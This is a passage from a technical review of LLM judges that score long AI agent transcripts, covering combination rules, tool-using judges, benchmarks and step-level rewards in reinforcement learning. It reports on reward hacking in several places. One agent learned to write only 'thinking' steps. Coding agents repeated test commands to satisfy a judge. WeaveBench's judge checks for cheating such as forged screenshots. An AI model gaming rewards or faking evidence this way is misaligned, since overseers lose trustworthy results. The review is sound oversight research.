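All three beat CHIEF, but CHIEF's score varies so much with the model that the size of the lead is weak evidence of which method is best. SOAP's result is impressive for a small model, but it comes from half of the runs, so each test has only 29 from Magentic-One.

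Good results on Who&When may not carry over to long runs. FALAT scored 2.8% on LongRCA Bench, the lowest of the six methods. This may be partly because it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since FALAT reached 18.0% with Kimi K3 on the 200-run subset, where reading the whole transcript at once scored 11.0%. Rafi and colleagues warn that summarising windows independently can miss links between distant steps, which matters more in a 150-step run than in a 10-step run. LongRCA Bench's comparison doesn't include TrajDebug, SOAP or ReCast.

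### Causes, consequences and combination rules

The minimum rule judges a run by its lowest-scoring piece, and these experiments suggest that this piece often contains a consequence of the original mistake rather than the mistake itself. That doesn't matter if the judge only has to pass or fail the run. Consequences even help, because an early mistake that the judge misses may produce several obvious errors later, and flagging any of them fails the run. A judge that finds the exact cause in 24% of failed runs could still reject most of them.

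A developer who uses the lowest score to decide what to fix may fix the wrong thing. In the airline example, they might improve the agent's handling of payments, when its real mistake was to offer a forbidden upgrade. Choosing the earliest suspicious step doesn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues took the earliest of SOAP's five highest-scoring steps, accuracy on the short Who&When runs fell to 21.2%, about half of what they got by taking the single highest-scoring step.

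Rules that count flags can count one mistake several times, because a judge may also flag later steps that build on it, as in AgentProcessBench. A rule that needs two flags to fail a run could therefore fail a run with one minor mistake that spread but pass a run with a single act of serious harm. The mean has the same bias. Grouping related flags before counting them, as TrajDebug does, would bring the count closer to the number of separate mistakes.

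Some failures have no single cause. Suppose the agent in the billing run alters the production database at step 47 and, independently, sends customer records to an outsider at step 52. If the agent would repeat the second act after a correction to the first, fixing either step alone still leaves a bad run. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would give the expected result:

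$$S^*\in\arg\min_{S}\,|S| \quad \text{such that correcting every step in } S \text{ restores the result}.$$

Here that set is steps 47 and 52. In practice, FALAT looks for one step per run, to match the labels in Who&When. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be imprecise when several errors interact.

The smallest set isn't always unique. In the earlier refund example, three refunds of £400, at steps 12, 32 and 52, exceed a total limit of £1,000. Removing any one of them keeps the total within the limit, so each is a smallest set by itself. Step 12 is the earliest, but that refund was allowed when the agent made it, and the limit was broken only at step 52. A judge that must name one step should choose step 52, but its note has to cite all three refunds to show why.

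## Tests of judges that search a transcript with tools

A judge has to find three refunds that lie 20 steps apart before it can cite them. A tool-using judge keeps the transcript outside its context and searches it for passages as it needs them. It can also check files or databases that the transcript only describes.

### How the search works

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge as a loop:

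$$\hat{y} = g(s_T), \quad \text{where} \quad s_{t+1} = u\big(s_t, a_t, \Omega(a_t)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

The state $s_t$ holds what the judge has found so far, starting with the task. The policy $\pi$ picks the next action $a_t$, such as a search, and $\Omega(a_t)$ is the result. The function $u$ adds the result to the state, and when the loop ends at $T$, $g$ turns the final state into a verdict. Reading fixed chunks with a running memory is a special case in which $\pi$ always opens the next chunk and $T$ is the number of chunks. A judge that searches can use each result to choose where to look next, and stop when it judges the evidence sufficient. You et al. caution that such a stopping signal isn't in itself a calibrated measure of confidence.

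Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, give a concrete set of tools. Their system, AggAgent, combines up to eight attempts at the same task into one answer. It starts with only the question and some statistics on each attempt, such as its number of steps, and has four tools:

- `get_solution` returns the final answer of one attempt or of all of them.
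- `search_trajectory` looks for keywords in one attempt and returns the best-matching steps.
- `get_segment` returns the full text of a range of steps.
- `finish` submits the combined answer with a reason.

AggAgent typically fetches the answers once, runs many keyword searches, and opens full passages only when the search results aren't enough. A judge of agent runs would also benefit from a tool that lists the user's messages, and from access to the files and accounts the agent worked on. That access should be read-only, because text in the environment could manipulate the judge, and a careless check could change the evidence.

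### Two searches of the billing run

A successful search of the 60-step example might go like this:

| Action | What the judge learns |
|---|---|
| Open the request and step 60 | The user wants a billing fault fixed, and the agent reports success |
| List the user's messages | Step 4 forbids changes to the production database |
| Search for commands that write to a database | Step 47 runs a script that updates records |
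| Open steps 45–49 | The script changed customers' records at a certain address |
| Search for that address | A settings file at step 9 shows that it is the production database |
| Search for a later permission from the user | There is none |
| Stop | The run fails, because step 47 broke the rule from step 4 |

The judge opens fewer than a dozen steps, yet it connects three facts that fixed chunks would separate.

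Now suppose the judge opens the request and the final report, then searches for "test". It reads steps 21 to 24, sees the agent break a test and repair it, finds no later errors, and passes the run. Each search was sensible, but the judge based them all on the opening request, so it never looked for a prohibition. Even a search for "production" would miss a message such as "leave the live data alone". As with chunk judges, the simplest protection is to give the judge all the user's messages, here in $s_0$.

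### AgentHorizon: the same models with and without tools

Lù and colleagues built AgentHorizon from recordings of people doing long computer tasks. Annotators wrote two closely related instructions, $A$ and $B$, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The recording of $A$ counts as a good run when paired with instruction $A$ and as a bad run when paired with instruction $B$, even though the work looks tidy and complete. The earlier example of a pentagon paired with a request for a triangle was made this way.

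The 425 pairs gave 850 candidate good runs and 850 bad ones. Reviewers dropped 327 of the good candidates because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, which left 1,373 items. Lù and colleagues set aside 162 for developing prompts and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models, acting as judges with tools, each gave eight verdicts on every item. Items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard subset, which has 227 good runs and 301 bad ones. The other 683 form the easier subset.

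In the direct condition, a model received the action and a small screenshot for every step in one call. In the tool condition, it worked inside a coding agent's harness (the software that provides tools and manages context) and could open any screenshot and a text file of the actions. The table covers the eight models tested both ways on the hard subset. A missing or malformed verdict counts as an error.

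| Model | Balanced accuracy: direct | With tools | Errors on good runs: direct | With tools | Errors on bad runs: direct | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | 43.6 | 28.2 | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 15.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | 14.1 | 32.6 | 52.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 | 4.8 | 22.9 | 56.1 | 47.8 |
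| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 29.5 | 51.5 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 68.1 |

Tools helped four models and hurt four, though with this many runs a difference of two or three points could be noise. GPT-5.5, which used OpenAI's Codex, gained 12.3 points and was the only model to improve on both good and bad runs. Qwen 3.6 27B, which used the open-source harness OpenCode, lost 7.2 points because it made four times as many errors on good runs. Five of the eight models made fewer errors on bad runs with tools but more on good ones, so tools mainly made them stricter.

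Judges seem to do better when they look at more of a run, up to a point. The two Gemma models opened about one screenshot per run, although the recordings had a median of 121 steps. With tools, they made errors on roughly 70% of the bad runs. In a separate test, a judge that had the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots reached only 57.7%. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and gained almost nothing.

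**Failure cases.** Claude Opus 4.7, tested only with tools, reached 76.0%. In one run, someone finished a project-management task in Trello and Slack but posted the update to a channel for all staff, which the instruction hadn't asked for. Opus wrongly passed the run, perhaps because all the requested work was done. In another, Opus rejected a good run because a copy of a code repository was in the program's default folder instead of the one Opus thought the instruction required. GPT-5.5 judged both runs correctly.

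Side effects remained the hardest failures to identify. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 with Codex rejected the run and named the right type of failure for 24.1% of bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. No other tool-using judge managed more than 12.1% on side effects. (A judge that rejected the run but called the failure a misunderstanding gets no credit here, so these figures understate how many such runs the judges rejected.)

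### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the tools

The two conditions also differed in how judges saw the screenshots. Direct judges saw every screenshot shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, and for the Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, four screenshots were combined into one image. Judges with tools could open screenshot files one at a time, presumably at a higher resolution. Sharper images may explain some of GPT-5.5's gain, but they can't explain why Qwen did worse with tools.

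Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-5.5's score fell from 80.9% to 77.2% when Lù and colleagues replaced Codex with OpenCode. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with Codex, 70.4% with OpenCode and 51.2% with a third harness, OpenHands. The direction of the result is the same with Codex and OpenCode, but the size of any tool effect depends heavily on the harness.

Open-weight models with tools determined which items counted as hard, and one of them was a close relative of Qwen 3.6. The hard subset may therefore contain the runs that Qwen tends to misjudge when it uses tools. The easier subset has the opposite bias because it consists of items that such judges mostly got right. Yet Qwen 3.6 27B did slightly worse there with tools (93.6%) than when judging directly (96.0%), while GPT-5.5 rose from 84.4% to 92.6% with tools. The selection of hard items therefore probably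 exaggerates Qwen's loss from using tools without causing it.

All the bad runs are also near misses by competent people. They contain no crashes, loops or gradual drift, so the results may not apply to ordinary agent failures.

### AJ-Bench: evidence outside the transcript

*AJ-Bench* tests a different advantage of tools: access to evidence outside the trajectory. Its 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories cover web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software. The plain judge reads only the trajectory, while the tool-using judge can also visit web pages for search tasks, query the database or open the finished spreadsheet. For the data-system and office tasks, the experimenters replay the agent's actions to restore the environment as the agent left it.

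Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek beat Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model and the best judge without tools at 75.1, but GPT-5 mini did not. GPT-5 mini gained the most on office tasks, 18 to 31 points. DeepSeek gained 25 points on PowerPoint tasks and 19 on searches that require several linked facts.

The error rates show where DeepSeek's gains came from.

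| Task | Runs | False passes: plain | With tools | False alarms: plain | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 129 | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Word | 24 | 38.9% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Excel | 38 | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

On file and PowerPoint tasks, tools removed most of the false alarms but almost none of the false passes, the reverse of the usual pattern in AgentHorizon. A likely reason is that a plain judge in *AJ-Bench* often can't tell whether the work succeeded, and opening the finished file shows that it did. In AgentHorizon, the recording already contains the evidence, and looking more closely mostly gives the judge more reasons to object.

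The baseline on file tasks is also weak. Both plain judges had F1 scores of about 60, while a judge that accepted every run would score about 62, because the published rates imply that about 45% of those runs were good.

Tools lowered some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks, and GPT-5 mini, when run in a different agent framework, scored lower on broad searches with tools than without them. Raising the turn limit improved DeepSeek's scores on the four kinds of task tested, and the first few extra turns helped most.

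When DeepSeek misjudged a transcript, it had usually found evidence and then misread it or drawn the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a file of model code but made an irrelevant edit. The judge read the whole file and followed the agent's edit through the code, but never checked the faulty line. In another, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven pairs and considered the correct reading of the task, but then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

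Because the tools supply new evidence, these results don't show that searching a transcript is better than reading it. You et al. looked at the opposite situation, in which the judge compares two responses already in its prompt, and found no consistent advantage for tool-using and multi-step judges. On JudgeBench, one such benchmark, the best of them scored 66.7% and the best ordinary reasoning model scored 67.7%, though the underlying models differed.

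### WeaveBench's judge in use

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with tools to score agents on 114 tasks that need both a graphical desktop and a command line. The best attempts take a median of 76 tool calls. The judge is GPT-5.5, which starts fresh for every run and can open files, view images one at a time and run shell commands.

It splits each required output into three to eight clauses, such as "the trace list contains at least 100 items". It marks each clause satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and must cite evidence for the mark. The score for an output is

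$$c = \frac{n_{\text{satisfied}} + 0.5\,n_{\text{partial}}}{n_{\text{total}}},$$

with a cap of 0.4 if the agent missed an essential clause. The judge then rates the run on eight dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_8$, including correct tool use and whether the evidence is genuine. Meanwhile it looks for nine kinds of cheating, such as drawing a fake screenshot or copying the expected values into the result. The final score is

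$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge finds cheating,} \\ \min\!\big(\tfrac18\sum_i d_i,\; d_{\text{deliv}}\big) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{\text{deliv}}$ is the score for the correctness of the outputs. A run passes at 0.8. The design combines several of the earlier rules: a mean across dimensions, a minimum so that good conduct can't hide bad output, and an any-failure rule for cheating.

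GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when the judge saw only the final outputs, and 33.3% with the full judge. The pass rates of three other GPT models also fell by at least 10 points. Li and colleagues conclude that grading only the outputs greatly overestimates agents, and their examples of forged screenshots make that believable. But the two judges differ in what they penalise as well as what they read, and a lower pass rate doesn't show that the rejected runs were bad. The only published checks of the judge are spot checks by a co-author, with no false-alarm rate measured against independent human labels.

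That rate matters because any one of the nine patterns can set the score to zero. If the judge wrongly found each pattern in 1% of honest runs, and these errors were independent, it would give 8.6% of honest runs a zero. The judge must quote the offending passage and report at least 85% confidence, which should keep the rate down, but nobody has shown that its stated confidence is accurate.

### Searching compared with reading every chunk

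A judge that searches avoids most of the irrelevant text and can compare distant steps. The closest evidence that adapting the search helps comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared AggAgent with a system that retrieved passages from the same transcripts once, then wrote an answer. With three different models, AggAgent's average score was 3.5, 3.8 and 1.0 points higher than that of the best retrieval method for each. AggAgent's reading added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising every transcript added 41% and gave lower scores.

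However, this test measured question answering rather than judging, and AggAgent could compare eight attempts and search where they disagreed. A judge with a single transcript and a confident final report may find nothing to prompt a further search.

Reading every chunk guarantees that the judge sees every step at least once. With a search, the chance of catching an error is

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{opens the evidence}) \times P(\text{recognises the error} \mid \text{opens it}),$$

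leaving aside lucky rejections. In the studies so far, recognising the error looks like the bigger problem. In the two groups of AggAgent failures large enough to be informative, misread evidence accounted for 58% and 68% of cases, and failure to retrieve it for about 11%. But these tasks came with a clear question. If the judge doesn't know that a violation exists, as in the billing run, failure to open the evidence could easily become the main problem.

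Software can at least record which steps the judge opened. A verdict of "no problem found" is weaker if the judge opened only 12 of 121 screenshots, so a team could require the judge to open a minimum share of the steps before accepting a pass.

Cost is harder to predict. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 processed an average of 514,000 input tokens per run and cost $0.40, while Gemini 3.1 Pro processed 1.39 million and cost $0.62. A search evidently isn't cheap even when the model skips most of the screenshots, presumably because it processes its growing context again at every call.

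A judge can also search differently each time, so two verdicts on the same run may rest on different evidence. It is unclear whether this makes scores less stable. Over three repetitions in *AJ-Bench*, DeepSeek's scores varied much less with tools than without them on file tasks, much more on Excel tasks, and about the same on PowerPoint tasks.

### A full pass followed by a search

Combining the two methods can offset the weaknesses of each. A chunk judge first reads the whole transcript and writes notes. A second judge then goes back to the original transcript to investigate the flags and open questions in those notes.

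The earlier chunk judge reads fifty pieces with $d=0.8$ and $f=0.02$. It raises about one stray flag per good run, so the second stage adds roughly one investigation. If the search dismisses 90% of stray flags and upholds 95% of correct ones, the effective rates become $f=0.002$ and $d=0.76$. Under the any-failure rule, false alarms fall from 64% to 9.5%, while false passes rise from 7.4% to 22%. Requiring two flags instead would give 26% false alarms and 45% false passes, so confirming flags by search is much better if the search is close to this reliable.

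Following up flags doesn't catch errors that span chunks, because a judge reading one chunk at a time doesn't flag them. To find them, the second judge still has to open every step that made a lasting change, as in two-stage judging, and read it alongside the user's messages.

RCTA, the method that performed best on LongRCA Bench, is close to this design. But it takes as given that the run failed, so its results don't show how often a combined judge would reject good runs.

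## Training runs that use step judgments as rewards

Developers also use judges' scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, each attempt is given a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A wrong score therefore misreports one run and also changes how the agent behaves in later ones.

### Why long tasks invite step rewards

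An agent usually gets its reward only at the end of a run. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training for agents that operate screens, describes runs of 50 to 200 steps in which the agent gets 1 for completing the task and 0 for every step before that. This reward doesn't show which actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

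Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent attempts the same task several times. An attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Training raises the probability of every action in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. If the reward in the billing example depends only on whether the fault is gone, the forbidden script at step 47 gets as much credit as the repair at step 24.

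When every attempt at a task fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. With a success rate of 2% and eight attempts per task, this happens on about 85% of tasks.

Step scores could fill the gap, but they are hard to obtain for agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that human labels cost too much for runs with hundreds of actions. Monte Carlo estimation has to restart a run from the middle many times, which is impossible once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. A judge that only reads the transcript avoids both problems.

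### Why summing scores rewards extra steps

The simplest way to use a step score is to make it the reward $r_t$ for that step. Training then credits each step with its return, the sum of all rewards from that step onwards:

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less. Suppose a judge scores steps from 0 to 1, and $\gamma=1$. Run A completes its task in ten good steps that score 0.9 each. Run B rereads files for forty harmless steps that score 0.6 each, and never finishes.

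| Reward for the run | Run A (succeeds) | Run B (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| Sum, plus 1 for success | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| Sum of (score − 0.7) | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the reward is a plain sum of step scores, the agent does best by rereading files forever, even with a bonus for success. Subtracting 0.7 from each score fixes this example. But if useful steps typically scored 0.65, the same subtraction would make the reward negative even for useful steps, and the agent would do best by giving up at once. Whether a sum favours long or short runs depends on where zero lies on the judge's scale, and that position is usually arbitrary.

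The mean and the minimum don't grow with length, although the minimum's tendency to fall as steps are added can favour short runs.

### Combination rules as rewards in mathematics

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of these rules in training. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses a second model to estimate expected returns. Four versions of the reward used the mean, product, maximum or minimum of a process reward model's step scores, and a fifth used an outcome reward model's score.

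The maximum did best on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, with a relative gain of 33%, while the mean and the minimum lowered accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, the outcome model did best, with a relative gain of about 18%, and every step-based reward lowered accuracy. In the experiments described earlier, which used the same rules only to rank finished solutions, results seldom differed by more than a point or two between rules.

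These results are weak evidence about which rule to use today. Versions of the model trained on only one of the two datasets solved just 0.5% to 2.6% of math problems, so a large relative gain may be small in absolute terms. Pan and colleagues also used different batch sizes and learning rates for different rules.

Their "outcome" model was also unusual because it learned from labels that recorded whether a solution contained any wrong step, which is the any-failure rule applied to human step labels. Each of the five rewards was a single number given at the end of the solution, so the training algorithm received no information about which step was wrong.

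*Stop Summation* (2025) keeps the credit at the level of steps but replaces the sum with the minimum. It transforms the scores so that, for every step up to the worst one, $w$, the rewards $r_i^*$ add up to the worst score:

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i^{*}=r_w=\min(r_t,\dots,r_n).$$

With minimum-based credit, the return stays within the range of a single score, however many steps follow. In a real training example, summed credit raised the probability of "thinking" steps, which usually scored high, and lowered the probability of incorrect solution steps. The model learned to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem, much like Run B. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the same example, minimum-based credit lowered the probability of every step, with the largest drop for the first incorrect step.

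Correct steps before the error also lose probability, because they get the same return as the error. This could be a serious problem for agents that make mistakes and fix them. In the billing example, the broken test at step 21 might set the return for the first 21 steps, and the repair at step 24 would not raise it. The example compares two ways of using the same scores, so it doesn't show that step scores work better than a check of the final answer.

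### A mean that counts unused actions

A mean has its own loophole, because an agent can take one excellent action and stop. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, close it for an agent that writes research proposals in at most five actions. A judge scores each action before the final write-up from −1 to 1, based on whether it explored something new and how much it contributed to the finished proposal. If the agent takes $N$ of $N_{\max}$ possible actions, each unused one counts as −1:

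$$R_{\text{proc}}=\frac{1}{N_{\max}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i-(N_{\max}-N)\Big).$$

With five slots, one action that scores 0.8 now earns −0.64, while five that score 0.2 each earn 0.2. But the formula can also be written as

$$R_{\text{proc}}=-1+\frac{1}{N_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i+1),$$

which is a sum again, with every term at least zero. Any extra action that scores above −1 raises the reward until the agent reaches the cap. With five actions and a judge that marks down repetition, this probably does little harm. With a cap of several hundred steps, it would bring back the incentive to pad.

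Adding the process reward to the outcome reward didn't clearly improve the agents' proposals, even though it required extra judge calls. For the main 8-billion-parameter agent, it raised the win rate against reference proposals on the same topics from 56.3% to 61.6% for originality, but lowered it from 29.9% to 26.2% for predicted citations. For a simpler agent, it lowered the originality win rate from 46.6% to 6.5% and the citation win rate from 24.9% to 2.1%, about where they had been before training. Kargupta and colleagues therefore use outcome reward alone in their main setup. Their outcome reward also comes from a language-model judge, so neither version had an objective check.

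### Judging a step after seeing what followed

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, the study in which hindsight changed a judge's ranking of steps, also used the judge's scores for training. The judge was JEV, a decision model, which answers a question with a probability instead of text. After each group of eight attempts, JEV gave every action $t$ in attempt $i$ a score $s_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm used

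$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+0.5\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of all actions in the group. Adding the score to the advantage, instead of the reward, means that it affects only its own step and never accumulates over a run. A padding step that scores below average becomes less likely.

The experiment varied what information JEV received and what it had to answer. The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the tasks came from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks the trained agent completed.

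| What the judge sees | Question for the judge | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, outcome reward only | – | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Steps so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Steps so far | Did this action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Whole run | Did this action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

Hindsight improved results most when the judge was asked whether the action helped. The question about success has the same answer at every step if the judge can see the whole run. When JEV answered that question with hindsight on recorded runs, it scored steps that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than steps that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when it answered whether the action helped. The best combination had its largest lead on tasks with a required order, such as heating a mug before putting it away. The agent trained with it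 completed 86.8% of those tasks, 7 to 16 percentage points more than agents trained with the other judge versions.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* gives better evidence about which question to ask a judge than about whether to use one. The outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper's training runs, so other differences in setup could explain part of the gap. The reported spreads come from repeating the evaluation three times, not the training.

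The judge cost only $22 to $30 per training run. For the 1.5-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, it cost about 0.16 cents per attempt, over 19,200 attempts of at most 30 actions each. But if the judge rereads the whole transcript for every action, the cost grows with the square of the transcript's length. At the same price per token, scoring 300 steps of a 150,000-token transcript this way would cost about $1.89, or about $36,000 for 19,200 attempts.

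### Dividing the outcome among the steps

*AttnSR* (2026) gets step rewards without a judge. It traces the agent's own attention weights back from the final step to estimate how much later steps drew on each earlier one, and turns the estimates into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. Step $k$ then receives

$$s_k=0.25\,C\,(R-\bar R)\,p_k,$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\bar R$ is a running average of past outcomes, and $C$ is a measure of confidence between 0 and 1. The agent still gets $R$ at the end. The step rewards can add up to at most 0.25, whether the run has ten steps or five hundred, so padding gains little.

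This method has one of the better comparisons with outcome reward alone, because both versions used the same 7-billion-parameter model, number of attempts and training settings. Of 274 ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved 266 with the step rewards and 250 without them. A control that gave later steps larger shares of the reward solved 253. On WebShop there was no detectable gain, and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, a small gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each method had only one training run, and nobody measured the extra computing time for reading the attention weights.

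Adapted versions of two other methods allow a rough comparison with judges on the same ALFWorld tasks. TARL, which uses a language model to grade each turn, solved 265 tasks, and AgentPRM, which trains a separate model to score steps, solved 252. So a step judge may well beat outcome reward alone here, but its calls add compute, and in this test it did no better than rewards taken from attention.

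### Agents that learned to satisfy the judge

A judge that influences training faces an agent that will exploit its mistakes. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, saw this happen with coding agents. Their system divides each run into the stages of a plan, and each stage has conditions that should hold when it ends. Code checks the conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest. If $\alpha$ is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1 for the stage, each step in that stage gets

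$$r=\begin{cases}\alpha+0.5\,\beta & \text{if the run succeeds,}\\ \alpha+0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

The four possible values are 1.5, 0.5, −0.8 and −1.2, so a bad stage in a successful run gets a higher reward than a good stage in a failed one. The system uses these rewards only when no attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because outcome scores are least informative then. For other tasks, it uses the outcome alone.

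The agents still found a way to cheat on one condition, which required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. Wang and colleagues therefore added simple software checks for repeated or empty commands. A step that fails a check gets a reward of −1 or lower, and passing adds no reward, so the agent can't collect reward from the checks themselves.

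After 30 training steps, the agent trained with these checks solved 56.0% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the agent trained without them solved 49.4%. The agent trained without checks repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the one trained with checks almost never repeated commands. Even with the hacked reward, the agent trained without checks solved more issues than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%, so a team that watched only the success rate could have missed the reward hacking.

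The full method also beat outcome reward over the same number of training steps. With outcome reward alone, the agent improved for about 15 steps and then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. But matching the number of steps doesn't match the compute, since the judge and the division into stages require extra model calls. The baseline was also easy to beat because it collapsed, and more careful tuning might have prevented the collapse.

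### Rewards that punish repairs

Penalties for wasted steps can discourage an agent from fixing its mistakes. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, describe the problem in agents that analyse satellite data. A successful run with $T$ turns and $E$ errors earns

$$R=10-0.1\,T-0.25\,E.$$

Suppose an agent makes twelve attempts at a task. Eleven succeed in eight turns without an error and earn 9.2 each. The twelfth makes three errors, recovers, and succeeds in 14 turns, earning 7.85. Since that is below the group's average, GRPO makes every action in the run less likely, including the ones that corrected the errors. If a run with a few errors still earns more than the average, GRPO makes those errors more likely.

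Ouyang and colleagues remove both kinds of update. If a run succeeds, the advantage of turn $t$ becomes

$$A_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and turn } t \text{ caused an error,}\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and turn } t \text{ belongs to the recovery,}\\ A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only turns after the last error count as recovery, so earlier repairs in the same run aren't protected. Repairs in failed runs aren't protected either. If the reward records only success or failure, the second line never applies, because a successful run can't be below average. Repairs in successful runs are therefore punished only as a side effect of the penalties for turns and errors.

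The ablation used a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 test tasks. The "detailed" reward includes the penalties above and gives failed runs partial credit for finding the right tools and completing the right data-processing steps. A failed run can earn at most 0.45, less than the 1.25 that a successful run earns if it uses all 25 turns and makes an error in each.

| Training | Tasks solved | Turns that caused an error |
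|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 58.5% | 10.3% |
| Outcome reward with masking | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Detailed reward without masking | 63.1% | 7.7% |
| Detailed reward with masking | 65.9% | 6.1% |

With masking, the model trained on the outcome reward solved six more tasks and the one trained on the detailed reward solved five more, so masking plausibly helps, but the gains are small enough to be partly noise. The comparison with outcome reward is fairly even on compute, because all versions start from the same model and none uses a judge. The partial credit comes from software that compares the run with a reference solution, so the experiment shows that information about steps can help but does not show that a judge could supply it.

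Ouyang and colleagues found a larger effect from choosing which examples to use for supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. After training on error-free runs, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 33.5% of tasks, and 57.4% of its turns caused errors, up from 45.8% before training. After training on successful runs that contained errors and repairs, it solved 37.5%. It did best, solving 41.5%, when the erroneous actions stayed in its context but it wasn't trained to produce them.

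This is a good reason not to filter training data with the any-failure rule, which would discard the runs that teach recovery. However, the masks detect only explicit errors and violations of format or procedure rules. The forbidden script in the billing example ran without an error, so it would keep its full credit.

### Why a useful reward can be a poor verdict

*AttnSR* gives every intermediate step a reward whose sign depends only on whether the run succeeded, so a harmful step in a successful run gets a small bonus and a good step in a failed run gets a small penalty. These rewards would be useless for judging single steps, but they improved training on ALFWorld.

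Training can tolerate judging errors that would make a verdict wrong. If a judge scores every step 0.3 too high, subtracting the group average removes the bias, but with a fixed pass mark the same bias would let bad runs pass. Random errors also tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts, which can't happen in a verdict on a single run. The judge doesn't have to be good at the task itself. JEV, for example, completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions, about half as many as the agent it helped train.

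Accurate verdicts don't guarantee a good reward either. The stage judge in the coding experiment might have done well on runs from the untrained agent, which had not been trained to repeat commands for a higher score. Training then produced more of this repetition, which the judge misjudged.

A successful training run is therefore evidence that a judge's scores tend to favour useful actions in the agent's own attempts. It doesn't measure how often the judge would pass a bad run or fail a good one. A developer needs labelled runs from the trained agent to measure that, because the agent may have learned to do things the judge overlooks.

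## Chunked judging in monitoring and transcript-analysis tools

AI companies and evaluators also judge transcripts in pieces in their daily work, mostly to decide which ones a person should read. They have described their tools in some detail but published few error rates for them.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

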